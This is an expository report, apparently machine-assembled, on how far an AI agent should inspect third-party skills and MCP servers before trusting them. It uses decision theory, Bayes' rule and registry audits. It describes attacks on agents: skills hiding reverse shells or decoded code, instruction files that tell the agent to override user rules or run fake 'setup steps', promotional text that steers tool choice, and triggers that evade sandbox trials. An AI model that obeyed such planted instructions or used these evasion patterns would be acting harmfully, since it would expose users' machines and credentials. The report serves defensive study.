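# How much an autonomous agent should inspect third-party tools before trusting them

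## What an agent sees of a tool before using it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files and calling web services, and uses the results to choose the next step. Many of those actions go through tools, which are components the agent can call or load. The people who write and distribute tools (their publishers) are often strangers to whoever runs the agent. Before using such a tool, an agent usually has only a name and a short description written by the publisher. It can read the rest of the tool first, but that takes time and uses tokens, the word fragments that language models process and their providers charge for. Skipping the reading does no harm unless the tool is malicious, in which case the damage can be serious.

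### Skills, servers and registries

Third-party tools commonly reach agents in one of two forms. One is the skill, a folder that contains an instruction file named SKILL.md and sometimes scripts, reference documents and templates. An agent loads a skill to gain an ability, such as filling in PDF forms. According to the Agent Skills documentation, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed the format and released it as an open standard. Competing agents now load the same folders.

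An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and software. The agent's software requests a list of the server's tools. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs this exchange, the list gives each tool's name, its description and a schema of the inputs it accepts, sometimes with annotations about how the tool behaves. It does not include the code, which may be on a computer the publisher controls, where the agent cannot read it, or in a package that the user downloads and runs. The agent's software must treat the annotations as untrusted unless it already trusts the server, and the list may change over time.

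A skill acts with the agent's own permissions, and installing one typically gives it the full privileges of the local user with little scrutiny, according to *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Those privileges depend on where the agent runs. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* explains that a skill in Claude Code, a coding agent that works on the user's machine, has the same network access as any other program there, while a skill that a developer runs through Anthropic's API sits in a sealed container with no network access. A remote Model Context Protocol (MCP) server doesn't get the same access to the user's disk, but it receives whatever the agent sends it, and its replies go straight into the text that the model reads next. The protocol's maintainers tell developers to treat tools as "arbitrary code execution" and to get the user's consent before any call,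 which is hard for an agent working unattended to do.

Agents and users find tools in public directories called registries, but a listing there does not show that a tool is safe. The two skill registries that Liu and colleagues studied indexed more than 98,000 skills within three months of launch, mostly by crawling public code repositories, and neither vetted what it indexed. The official registry for MCP servers holds only metadata pointing to packages elsewhere. Its operators check that a publisher controls the account or web domain in a server's name, but they leave code scanning to package hosts and downstream marketplaces, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. They can take down malicious servers, but under their Model Context Protocol moderation policy they do not remove servers merely for having security vulnerabilities. ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent,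 provides slightly more information. Each record includes the owner, past versions, files, download counts and the status of a security scan, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*.

### Staged loading

Agents load skills in stages, a design called progressive disclosure. At start-up, the agent's software puts the name and description of every installed skill into the model's prompt. Agent Skills' *Specification* estimates that this takes about 100 tokens per skill and caps the description at 1,024 characters. When a request seems to match a description, the model opens that skill's SKILL.md, and the whole file enters the context window, the text the model can take into account at once. The file should be under 500 lines and its instructions under 5,000 tokens. Everything else in the skill's folder stays on disk until the instructions point to it. In Anthropic's worked example, a user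 asks for a summary of a PDF. The agent opens the PDF skill's SKILL.md, sees that the task involves no forms, and doesn't open the separate guide to filling them in.

Agents handle scripts differently from reference documents. When the instructions mention a script, the agent runs it with a command, and only the output enters the context window. A checking script of several hundred lines might add only the words "Validation passed". This is efficient, but it also means an agent using a skill in the ordinary way can execute code it has never read.

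Agents see little of a tool at first because context is limited and costs money. An agent with 20 skills starts with around 2,000 tokens of descriptions. Loading 20 instruction files of the maximum recommended length would take 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the task. Tools from MCP servers also take up context. Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search* puts the definitions of 50 tools at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. Crowded context also makes agents perform worse. GitHub's Copilot agent now looks up tool definitions on demand, and GitHub says that loading them all wasted context and led to poorer choice of tools. In Anthropic's internal tests of a similar lookup feature, token use fell by 85%, and the accuracy of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 79.5% to 88.1% on tasks with large tool libraries.

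The designers had good reasons, but they were optimizing for relevance. The model opens a file because the task seems to call for it, and nothing in the scheme leads it to do so because the publisher is unknown. The Agent Skills guide for people who build agents does suggest a trust check for skills that arrive inside a downloaded code repository, which is to load them only if the user has marked the folder as trusted. The user can decide this based on where the skill came from, without anyone having read it. The same guide recommends showing the model a list of a skill's other files without reading them in advance.

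### Four depths of inspection

Inspection means spending resources to check a tool beyond its description, and an agent can stop at several depths. The shallowest option is to read only the description, which gives the publisher's claims about what the tool does and when to use it. Those claims may be false because of how skills are structured. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) divides a skill into metadata, code and instructions. The metadata describes the skill's purpose to users and registries, while the code and instructions determine what happens when it runs. Nothing in the format forces the metadata to match the other two. Liu and colleagues describe a real skill that was presented as a calculator but whose script, calculate.py, contained a reverse shell, a few lines that connect to an attacker's machine and hand over control of the user's.

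Reading the instruction file catches attacks that work through language, such as an order to ignore the user's restrictions or to download and run a program as a "setup step". It would not have caught the calculator's script. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to judge skills from SKILL.md alone and found the same limit. It trained the model five times, and 42 malicious skills got past all five versions. Several of those files contained no sign of malice, perhaps because the harm was in code the model never received. An agent that reads the file to check it also takes a risk, because the instructions were written to steer the model reading them. When *SkillScreen* asked general-purpose models to judge skills, it marked each skill as untrusted in the request, which ordinary loading does not do.

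An agent can see a tool's scripts by reading all the bundled files, including the images, as Anthropic advises. But a package may fetch text or code from the internet when it runs, so the folder may not contain everything that affects safety. Even a reader who has every line may not know what the code is for. A script that reads a password from the computer's settings could be logging in to a service on the user's behalf or stealing the password, and Liu and colleagues give this ambiguity as their reason for going beyond static analysis. Automatic readers also miss some behavior. The one that Wu and colleagues built cannot follow code that chooses which function to call only while it is running.

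In a trial run, the agent or a screening service runs the tool somewhere it can do no damage and observes its behavior. Liu and colleagues did this with 4,287 skills that an earlier scan had marked as suspicious. They put each skill in an isolated container with fake passwords and access keys as bait, and monitored network traffic, file access and system calls. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs, under a 60-second limit. Such a trial can detect a theft as it happens, including one that depends on code fetched from elsewhere. It misses behavior that the trial fails to trigger, such as a script that waits for an hour or for a particular file name. The alarms also did not establish intent, since 762 skills set off at least one but only 157 counted as malicious after two of the researchers reviewed them all by hand.

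All of these depths of inspection are available only when the tool is a folder that someone can open. With a remote MCP server, the middle two are unavailable, and a trial shows only the server's replies, not what the publisher does with the data.

### Use, inspect or decline

Suppose an agent has to convert a batch of files from an obsolete format, and a registry offers a skill that would do it, written by an unknown publisher. Using the skill would be worth $10 more than finishing the task some other way. The agent can use it now, inspect it first, or decline it.

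A standard model from decision theory fits this choice. A benign tool brings a benefit B, here $10, and a malicious one causes a loss L. The base rate p is the probability that the tool is malicious, before any inspection. An inspection costs c, flags a share d of malicious tools (the detection rate), and wrongly flags a share f of benign ones (the false-alarm rate). An agent that inspects a tool declines it if it is flagged and uses it otherwise.

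| Choice | Tool is benign (probability 1 − p) | Tool is malicious (probability p) |
|---|---|---|
| Use now | B | −L |
| Inspect first | B − c if it passes; −c if wrongly flagged (share f) | −c if flagged (share d); −L − c if missed |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

The table omits tools that are bad but not malicious, and it treats L as one number, though a malicious converter might do anything from wasting a few minutes to emptying an account. It also slightly overstates c for the instruction file, which the agent would have to load anyway to use the skill.

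The expected value of a choice is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability:

- Use now: (1 − p)B − pL
- Inspect first: (1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − d)L − c
- Decline: 0

If L = $1,000 and p = 1%, both illustrative figures, using the converter unread is worth 0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $1,000, or minus 10 cents, so declining is slightly better. If only one tool in a thousand is malicious, using it unread is worth $8.99.

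What an inspection does is change the probability, and Bayes' rule gives the new one. After a flag, the probability that the tool is malicious is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

and after a pass it is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

How often a flag is correct depends heavily on p, the share of skills that are malicious. On attack families absent from its training data, the model that Huang and colleagues built caught 95.6% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 3.3% of benign ones. Their test set held 1,500 malicious skills and 447 benign ones, so about 99% of flags were correct. If the same model screened 10,000 skills of which 1% were malicious, it would flag about 96 of the 100 malicious skills and about 327 of the 9,900 benign ones at those rates, and only 23% of flags would be correct. A pass would be much more informative, since roughly one in 2,200 of the skills that passed would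 be malicious.

With these rates, inspecting the converter first is worth $9.13 minus c, compared with a loss of 10 cents from using it uninspected. But the rates may not hold for tools from new sources. When Huang and colleagues tested on skills from sources that the model had never seen, detection stayed high at 97.3%, but the false alarm rate rose to 36%. At the same 1% base rate, fewer than 3% of flags would then be correct, and inspecting first would be worth $6.07 minus c. Nearly all of the $3.06 drop is the value of harmless converters that the agent would reject.

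## How much a description reveals about the contents

In those calculations, only an inspection could change p, the probability that the converter is malicious. But an agent has already read the publisher's description when it decides whether to inspect, and the description might also be evidence. How much it should change p depends on whether attackers write different descriptions from honest publishers, and on what attackers would have to give up to write the same ones.

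### Free claims and costly ones

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in terms of odds. The odds that a tool is malicious are p / (1 − p), and finding a claim in its description multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = p / (1 − p) × P(claim | malicious) / P(claim | benign)

The two probabilities are the shares of malicious and of benign tools whose descriptions contain the claim. Suppose 90% of honest publishers of file converters write "works offline". If 90% of attackers write it too, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a p of 1% stays at 1%. If careless attackers wrote it only half as often, the ratio would be 0.5 and p would fall to 0.5%. With the earlier figures of a $10 benefit and a $1,000 loss, using the converter without inspecting it would then be worth $4.92 instead of minus 10 cents. But once agents relied on the phrase, attackers would have a reason to add those two words,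 and the ratio would return to 1.

A tool's description is what economists call cheap talk, because publishing it does not in itself change anyone's payoff. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* that a cheap-talk game always has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information. If the sender always wants the receiver to do the same thing, the messages carry no information in any equilibrium. This applies when an agent tries to judge from a description whether a tool is malicious, since honest publishers and attackers both want the agent to use it.

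Cheap talk can still be informative on other questions. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that it is never credible. Its credibility depends on whether the two sides' interests overlap. Someone who publishes a PDF converter gains little when an agent calls it to look up the weather, so a description can be a fair guide to what a tool is for while revealing nothing about whether it is safe.

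A claim can be credible despite a conflict of interest if making it costs dishonest senders more than honest ones. The classic example is education, from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). *Signaling, Screening, and Information* gives a version in which employers see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant is, and a year of education costs one group c₁ dollars and the other a smaller sum, c₂. If employers pay a premium w for e years of education, and c₂e < w < c₁e, the second group will get the education and the first will not, so employers can tell the groups apart.

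A signal is useful only if it is harder for attackers to produce than for honest developers. A $50 listing fee might make things worse, because someone who expects to steal thousands will pay it more readily than a hobbyist who gives a converter away. Control of a well-known company's web domain is a better signal, because the company already has it and an attacker would have to break in. The official MCP registry's check on who controls the domain in a server's name therefore has some value, although a newly bought domain would prove very little.

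Suppose that half of benign converters come from the verified domain of an established company and only 1% of malicious ones do (both figures are illustrative). For a converter from such a domain, the likelihood ratio is 0.02, and p falls from 1% to 0.02%. Using it unread is worth $9.80, so there is much less reason to inspect it. For a converter without such a domain, p rises to about 2%, and using it unread is worth minus $9.80. Half of the honest publishers are in this second group, which is a drawback of relying on reputation.

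### Declared and actual capabilities

A mismatch between a skill's description and its contents would be alarming if mismatches were rare. Wu and colleagues measured how often the two match, using a fixed list of 29 capabilities, such as reading sensitive files, making outbound web requests and transmitting credentials. For each skill, they built a set of declared capabilities and a set of actual ones. To build the declared set, a parser read the metadata's structured fields and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read its prose. To build the actual set, program-analysis tools scanned the code and the same model read the instructions. A capability proposed by the model counted only if the model could quote a supporting passage from the skill. Any capability in only one set was a mismatch.

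One skill for editing presentations declared only that it would read, write and list files. A single line in its 38-kilobyte script decoded a hidden string and ran it, which opened a reverse shell every 30 seconds. Two Claude models classified the skill as safe, one on the grounds that its core functionality required decoding and running code. Comparing the script with the declared capabilities still flagged the line, because the skill had not declared that it would decode or run code.

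Among 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry, Wu and colleagues found 250,706 mismatches between the capabilities that skills declared and those they used, and 80.0% of the skills had at least one. The 80.0% figure leaves out mismatches that fitted none of their categories and counts skills with the same name once. On a fuller count, the share is 91.0%. Slightly more than half of the mismatches were capabilities that a skill used but didn't declare, and the rest were capabilities that it declared but never used.

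A mismatch alone is therefore weak evidence of malice. Malicious skills often have undocumented features, as the presentation editor with the reverse shell did, but so do most harmless ones. Suppose 1% of skills are malicious and all of them have a mismatch. Since 80% of all skills have one, finding a mismatch raises p only to 1.25% (0.01 / 0.80). On the fuller count it raises p to 1.1%. An agent also has to read the contents to find the mismatch, so it would do the work of an inspection and learn almost nothing from the result.

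Wu and colleagues then sorted the mismatches by apparent intent, using rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. Of the 163,754 mismatches they classified, they attributed 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. Documentation errors were the largest group, at 38.2%, and credential theft accounted for 8.2%. The oversight figure includes 8,004 ambiguous cases, but excluding them changes the split by only one percentage point.

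The split depends more on what counts as a mismatch. The rules label a capability that a skill declares and never uses as innocent, and these unused declarations make up about two-fifths of the total. If all of the adversarial labels fall on undeclared capabilities, about 31% of those are adversarial. That is still a minority, but it is a good deal more than 18.9%. The proportion also varies greatly with what the publisher left out:

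| Undeclared behavior | Share labeled adversarial |
|---|---|
| Copying data from one file to another | 8% |
| Reading or writing files | 10% |
| Running other programs | 12% |
| Using the network | 37% |
| Handling passwords and keys | 56% |
| Reading data and then sending it out | 58% |
| Downloading code and running it | 86% |
| Decoding hidden code and running it | 90% |
| Instructions that override the agent's rules or conceal actions | 96% |

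These percentages come from classifier labels, and some of them follow from the classifier's rules. The first rule labels any instruction-level threat as an attempt to hijack the agent, so a figure near 100% in that row was almost guaranteed. Another rule labels a skill as credential theft if it handles a credential and makes an outbound request. The analysis does not record where the data goes, so a skill that logs in to its own service can be labeled as credential theft. Two people checked 150 mismatches by hand and mostly agreed that the skills had the capabilities identified, but nobody checked the labels for intent.

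A list of specific mismatches between a skill's description and its contents helps a reviewer who is already reading the skill. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 of 44 real malicious skills from the files alone. With the list, and a rule that overrode the model when the findings were severe, the system caught 28. False alarms rose from 3 to 11 among 502 benign skills.

MCP servers seem to have fewer mismatches than skills, though the studies measure different things. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found that 9.93% had descriptions inconsistent with their code. It counted descriptions that misstated a tool's function or omitted a side effect, whereas Wu and colleagues counted any difference between two lists of capabilities. The 9.93% is also a rate per tool, while a skill is a whole package.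 Many servers offer several tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one inconsistent tool. The most common fault was describing features that the code did not contain, which looks more like optimism than fraud.

An innocent mismatch can still do damage. One tool was described as converting a "local PDF file" but uploaded the file to an outside service. Another was described as requiring the user's approval for each order on a trading exchange, but it submitted orders without approval. For an agent handling confidential files or someone's money, the publisher's motive hardly matters. The earlier model, which divides tools into malicious and benign, does not include these losses.

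### How agents respond to sales text

Descriptions also influence which tools an agent uses. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, gave models two copies of the same tool and edited the description of one. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used suitably edited copies more than ten times as often as the originals. In an early version of the paper, *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, most of this effect came from adding one sentence, which called the tool the most effective for its purpose and said it "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. Adding "Developed by Google", which anyone can write in a description, also led GPT-4.1 to favor the edited copy, by 66.7% to 46.5%, but made no difference to Qwen2.5-7B.

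The most effective sentence combined praise with an order to use the tool, so it is hard to say which worked. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Agent-Facing Information Design in LLM Tool Registries*, tested the praise separately. They built each pair of listings from a shared factual core, an optional phrase of praise, an optional specification, and neutral filler to equalize the length. The specification made a checkable claim ("Forecast grid resolution 9 km"), and the praise did not ("A world-class weather forecast tool"). Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, had to call exactly one tool from each pair, and each pair ran in both orders. Wang and Zhang registered their hypotheses and analysis before the main trials.

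Combining four kinds of praise raised the praised tool's share of picks from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini, about 43 points in each case. A specification alone raised it by 28 points for nano and 40 for mini. A single superlative raised it by about as much, 31 and 39 points, so being checkable did not make the specification more persuasive.

In the trial, the models had little reason to trust the stated resolution of the forecast grid, because neither could check it and no publisher would have suffered for inventing it. A specific, checkable claim is harder to fake than a vague one only if somebody checks it.

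Picking the praised tool did no harm when the two tools were otherwise alike. In other pairs, the praised tool could not do the task, and praise raised its share of picks from 6% to 18% for nano and from 0% to 14% for mini. All of those bad picks involved numerical limits, such as an email tool capped at 3 recipients when the message had to reach 120. When the limit was a category, such as a forecast tool that covered only the United States for a question about Nairobi, neither model picked the wrong tool. Praise also did little for a tool that openly requested the user's contacts and precise location in its description without needing them, adding 3 points with nano and none with mini. That is mildly reassuring about intrusive tools with honest descriptions, but an attacker would leave the request out of the description.

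The order of the list mattered more than any of this. When the two listings were identical, the first one's share of picks was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's.

Wang and Zhang call their results provisional because independent raters have not finished checking that the praise contains no factual claims. Both models are small, and mini ran in only 3 of the 11 task areas in the main analysis. In three other areas the researchers had held back, stacked praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini, though no single kind of praise passed its preregistered test there.

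In an earlier, exploratory set of experiments, five models, including the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked a sales-heavy description over a neutral one in 83% of 1,124 trials. Claude looked the least susceptible, at 68%, but it tended to pick whichever tool came second, which hid part of the effect. In the two task areas where it had no such tendency, it picked the sales-heavy description 89% of the time. The sales-heavy text was also longer and included words like "fastest", and Wang and Zhang had chosen the task areas because earlier runs showed large effects there. The experiments therefore suggest that larger models can be susceptible too, but they are poor evidence of how large the effect is.

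If praise in a description makes an agent more likely to pick a tool, publishers have a reason to write it. An earlier version of the paper argued that all of them would end up doing so, and the argument remains in the current version as a simplified model. In the model, N publishers offer identical tools, and praise multiplies a tool's weight in the agent's choice by κ. The publishers share revenue r in proportion to how often their tools are picked. If they all use praise, each earns r/N minus the cost of writing it. A publisher who stops saves that cost, but its revenue falls to r / (κ(N − 1) + 1). Universal praise is therefore stable when κ is above 1 and praise costs less than r/N − r / (κ(N − 1) + 1).

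Wang and Zhang estimate κ at about 10 for mini. With five publishers, one who dropped the praise would fall from 20% of the picks to about 2%, so nearly any affordable amount of copywriting is worth paying for. All the publishers would be better off if none of them paid for it. The estimate comes from choices between two tools, so applying it to five relies on the model's assumptions. The model also has only one round and identical tools, so a publisher cannot lose customers by overselling. But it shows why praise would stop distinguishing tools even in a registry with no attackers.

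### Making descriptions informative

Wang and Zhang propose that registries list capabilities and limits in structured fields, hide sales text until the agent has chosen, and randomize the order of listings. They tested the first two on tasks with numerical limits, where the tool that could not do the task carried the praise. The capable tool's share of picks was:

| Format of the listings | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
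|---|---|---|
| Prose, with praise | 49% | 89% |
| Structured fields, with praise in a separate field | 75% | 87% |
| Structured fields only | 88% | 100% |

Both changes helped nano, but mini's whole gain came from removing the praise, and the fields made no clear difference to it. These results rest on only four numerical limits. In the held-back task areas, nano improved again, by 25 points in total, while mini picked the capable tool every time in all three formats. Listing tools in random order gives no more information about them, but it prevents a publisher from gaining by being listed first.

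Telling agents about the sales text was less effective than removing it. In the exploratory experiments, a "Sponsored" label reduced picks of the sales-heavy tool by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models. Warning agents in their instructions that some tools came from commercial partners had no detectable effect in four of the five.

A publisher can falsely claim "Network access: none" as easily in a structured field as in a sentence, and Wang and Zhang did not test any way of verifying the fields. Shi and colleagues recommend that registries check descriptions against code before publication and reject clear mismatches. They also recommend that the software that runs agents isolate doubtful tools and restrict what those tools can send out. Such restrictions could be combined with the declared fields to make false declarations less useful to attackers. If the agent's software blocks every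 capability that the publisher did not declare, an attacker who writes "Network access: none" cannot send stolen files anywhere.

Wu and colleagues suggest mandatory declarations of capabilities to fix innocent mismatches. These would also make the remaining mismatches stronger evidence of malice. If only 10% of benign skills had a mismatch, and every malicious one still did, finding one would raise p from 1% to 9%. Attackers could respond by declaring everything their skills do. The agent would then see, for example, that a file converter asks for passwords and network access, and could decline it without opening its files.

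## What audits of registries found and what a sample can show

The 1% base rate in the converter example was an assumption. Several groups have tried to measure what share of skills are malicious or dangerous, and their figures range from 0.16% to more than 25%. The figures differ mostly because the groups counted different things and chose skills in different ways. The lowest figure also depends on an assumption about some 94,000 skills that nobody ran.

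### The audit of 98,380 skills

In January 2026 Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two registries and audited them in two stages, with a light check of every skill and a more intensive check of those flagged. The first stage searched scripts for 14 patterns from known attacks, such as code that downloads a program and immediately runs it. A language model, GPT-5.2, also read the instruction files for orders to override the user or conceal actions. This stage flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%. The second stage used the sandbox runs and manual review described earlier and confirmed 157 malicious skills, which is 3.7% of the flagged skills and 0.16% of the whole collection.

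Few of the 157 skills are likely to have been wrongly labeled malicious, because both reviewers had to reach that judgment independently and the registries removed 147 of the 157 within 30 days of being notified. Because of those removals, the 0.16% rate mostly counts skills that are no longer available. An agent that uses those registries today faces the malicious skills that the audit missed and any that attackers have added since.

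One actor made 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%), each imitating a different brand. All 85 contained the same 26 lines of text, including an assurance that the user's credentials "are never transmitted". Without this actor, the rate would have been 0.07%. The rate was 0.19% in the larger registry and 0.08% in the smaller one. The researchers' label for the actor suggests that all 85 skills were in the larger registry. If so, excluding them removes the rest of the difference between the registries.

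Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, cite a report by the security firm Antiy on a single campaign that put 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, over seven times as many as Liu and colleagues confirmed in two registries. The base rate in a given month can therefore depend on whether one prolific attacker is active, and an agent that relies on last month's rate could be wrong by a large factor.

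Liu and colleagues also report that undocumented features appeared in 0% of basic attacks and 100% of advanced ones, but only because a basic attack by definition has none and an advanced attack has at least one. Of the 157 skills, 115 (73%) had at least one undocumented feature, which is more informative, though many harmless skills have them too.

### Why other audits report higher rates

Many of the higher figures don't measure malice. An earlier scan cited by Liu and colleagues flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, and a Cisco scanner flagged 10.7% as critical. Nobody established in either case whether the suspicious code was meant to do harm or whether it would run at all. Liu and colleagues' reference list describes the 10.7% as a false-positive rate.

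*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) separates whether a skill is meant to cause harm from how much harm its capabilities would allow, which such figures mix together. A well-meant skill that can run any command could still do a lot of harm. The paper cites a study by Nöther and colleagues in which most of 473 popular skills had some configuration that would carry out a malicious action. That is a reason to be careful with the settings, but it is very weak evidence about the publishers' intentions.

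Even within one registry, the reported rate of unsafe skills can depend on which scanners and labels are counted. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) collected the results of the three scanners that ClawHub showed for its skills in June 2026. One scanner uses a language model, another looks for patterns in code, and the third is VirusTotal, which pools the results of many antivirus engines. Of the 61,990 skills scanned by all three, at least one scanner flagged 24,148 (39%), while all three flagged only 446 (0.7%). Nearly all the flags were "suspicious" rather than "malicious". The language-model scanner labeled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious, and VirusTotal labeled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious. Counting only VirusTotal's "malicious" labels would give a rate of about 0.3%.

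Manual review usually finds fewer malicious skills than the initial flags suggest. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored the instruction files of 138,133 skills and flagged 1.75%, but the highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools, which need to contain dangerous-looking commands. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of 3,984 skills but confirmed only 76 malicious payloads, which would be 1.9% of the skills if each was in a different one.

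Snyk's 1.9% is about 12 times the rate Liu and colleagues found, although both rates include only confirmed malicious skills. Different registries may explain much of the gap. Snyk's marketplaces included ClawHub, where attackers were very active in early 2026. At the start of February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills detected over a few days. Liu and colleagues had collected their skills in January from registries that index public repositories.

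Selection probably explains most of the highest figure for outright malice. In VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), 6,637 of 35,878 skills (18.5%) were malicious. The sample consisted of skills submitted to VirusTotal, and people often submit a file because it worries them. The malicious total also includes demonstrations with harmless payloads, such as opening the Calculator app. In June the same service had labeled only about 0.3% of ClawHub's skills malicious. The methods and months differ, so selection may not explain the whole gap, but an agent browsing a registry shouldn't use 18.5% as its p.

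Counts of malicious skills also depend on when they were taken. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories. Over the first half of 2026, the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to over 25,000. Some of that growth must reflect the growth of the repositories, since ClawHub alone nearly doubled between March and June. More recent counts can be harder to use. The headline figure in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) is a number of skills, not a rate. Dividing it by the 65,175 skills that ClawHub listed in June gives 0.9%, but this is the share of malicious skills only if all of them were listed there at the same time.

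| Audit | Skills | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious after a sandbox run and manual review | 0.16% |
| ESET, reported by Palmer | 900,000 | Blocked as malicious | 0.3% |
| ESET, reported by Palmer | 900,000 | Suspicious | 2.8% |
| *SkillsMetric* | 138,133 | Instruction file scored above a threshold | 1.75% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious payloads | 1.9% |
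| Snyk | 3,984 | At least one critical issue | 13.4% |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 | Malicious, among submitted skills | 18.5% |
| Xiong and Zhang | 61,990 | Flagged by all three scanners | 0.7% |
| Xiong and Zhang | 61,990 | Flagged by at least one scanner | 39% |

I expect that between 0.1% and 2% of skills from unknown publishers in public registries are malicious. That is a wide range for an agent deciding whether to read a skill.

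The audits that confirmed malice and did not start from submitted files all fall within it. None of them measured MCP servers, which Liu and colleagues left out because these servers work differently.

Skewed samples also distort estimates of how well scanners work. Guo and colleagues gathered 703 malicious skills from public sources and found that 81% came from two accounts, with nearly all of them using the same trick, a fake prerequisite that the agent is told to install. They then generated 3,214 more, covering a wider range of attacks, and kept only those whose malicious behavior they had observed in a sandbox. VirusTotal's detection rate differed by 66 percentage points depending on which malicious skills they used, which moved it from near the bottom of the 12 tools tested to the top. A detection rate measured on one large past campaign may be nearly useless for predicting how well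 a scanner will detect a different attack.

### Rates per download

A rate per listing would be the right p for an agent that picked listings at random, but agents and users favor some skills over others. What matters to them is the malicious share of downloads:

download-weighted rate = downloads of malicious skills / downloads of all skills

None of these audits reports that rate, but Xiong and Zhang's data show how much it could vary. On ClawHub, the most popular 1% of skills had 21.4% of all downloads, and the least popular half had 18.8%. Suppose that 0.16% of listings are malicious, and that each has the average number of downloads for its group. They would account for 0.06% of downloads if all of them were in the bottom half, and 3.4%, more than 50 times as much, if all of them were in the top 1%.

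Some malicious skills do become popular. The security company Zenity Labs found one family with 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* in August 2026. For comparison, all of ClawHub's skills had about 62 million downloads in June. The attackers had cloned existing skills and later added code that steals credentials, so some of the 1.7 million downloads may have been of harmless versions.

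Popularity is also poor evidence that anyone has read a skill. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment, though half of all listings had more than 500 downloads.

### What a clean sample proves

A two-stage audit can miss malicious skills at either stage. The overall base rate is a sum of two parts:

p = P(flagged) × P(malicious | flagged) + P(not flagged) × P(malicious | not flagged)

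In the audit by Liu and colleagues, the first part is 4.4% × 3.7%, or 0.16%. The second part is 95.6% times an unknown number, because the researchers classified the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern as "likely benign" without running them in the sandbox. Reporting 0.16% as the base rate means setting the unknown number to zero.

Someone could estimate it by drawing a random sample of the unflagged skills and examining each one thoroughly. Suppose that a sample of n skills contains nothing malicious. If a share x of the unflagged skills were malicious, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − x)ⁿ. The largest x that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

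(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05, so x ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A clean sample of 300 would therefore show only that x is probably below 1%. One percent of the 94,093 skills is about 940, six times as many as the audit confirmed.

That is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. At a base rate of 0.16%, using the $10 converter unread is worth $8.38, but 940 more malicious skills would raise the base rate to 1.1%, and using it unread would then lose about a dollar on average. To show that the unflagged skills include no more than another 157 malicious ones, an auditor would need to review about 1,800 of them and find none malicious. That is more than twice the 762 skills that Liu and colleagues reviewed by hand.

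The rule also assumes that the examination catches every malicious skill. If it catches only a share d of them, the limit for a clean sample of n skills becomes 3/(nd). With d = 50% and n = 300, the limit is 2%, or about 1,900 malicious skills.

Liu and colleagues did look for false negatives, but only among skills that the first stage had flagged. Of the 4,130 flagged skills that they had not confirmed as malicious, they reviewed a random 413:

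| What the reviewers found | Share of the 413 |
|---|---|
| Dormant triggers that had not fired within the 60-second limit | 93.2% |
| Legitimate security tools | 4.9% |
| Missed attacks that needed several sessions to run | 1.9% |

The last row contains eight skills, which suggests about 80 missed attacks among all 4,130 and would raise the overall rate from 0.16% to 0.24%. The first row represents about 3,850 skills and is much harder to interpret, because the paper does not establish how many of them would do harm if their triggers fired. If all of them would, the overall rate would be over 4%. This uncertainty is a good reason to treat the 157 as a lower bound, as Liu and colleagues do.

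Xiong and Zhang examined both skills that scanners had flagged and skills that no scanner had flagged. They started with 276 ClawHub skills for which they had an exact copy of the scanned version, and sampled 80 of the 122 flagged ones and 100 of the 154 unflagged ones. Two reviewers, who didn't see the scanners' results, judged whether each skill raised a concrete concern that a person should look at, which is a much broader test than malice. The researchers then weighted each skill by the number of skills it stood for, so that leaving out a larger share of the unflagged skills didn't bias the totals. About 24% of the unflagged skills raised such a concern. The best of the three scanners caught 61% of the skills that did, and the worst caught 22%. The 276 skills were not a random sample of the registry, but the results are still a reason not to assume that an unflagged skill is free of concerns.

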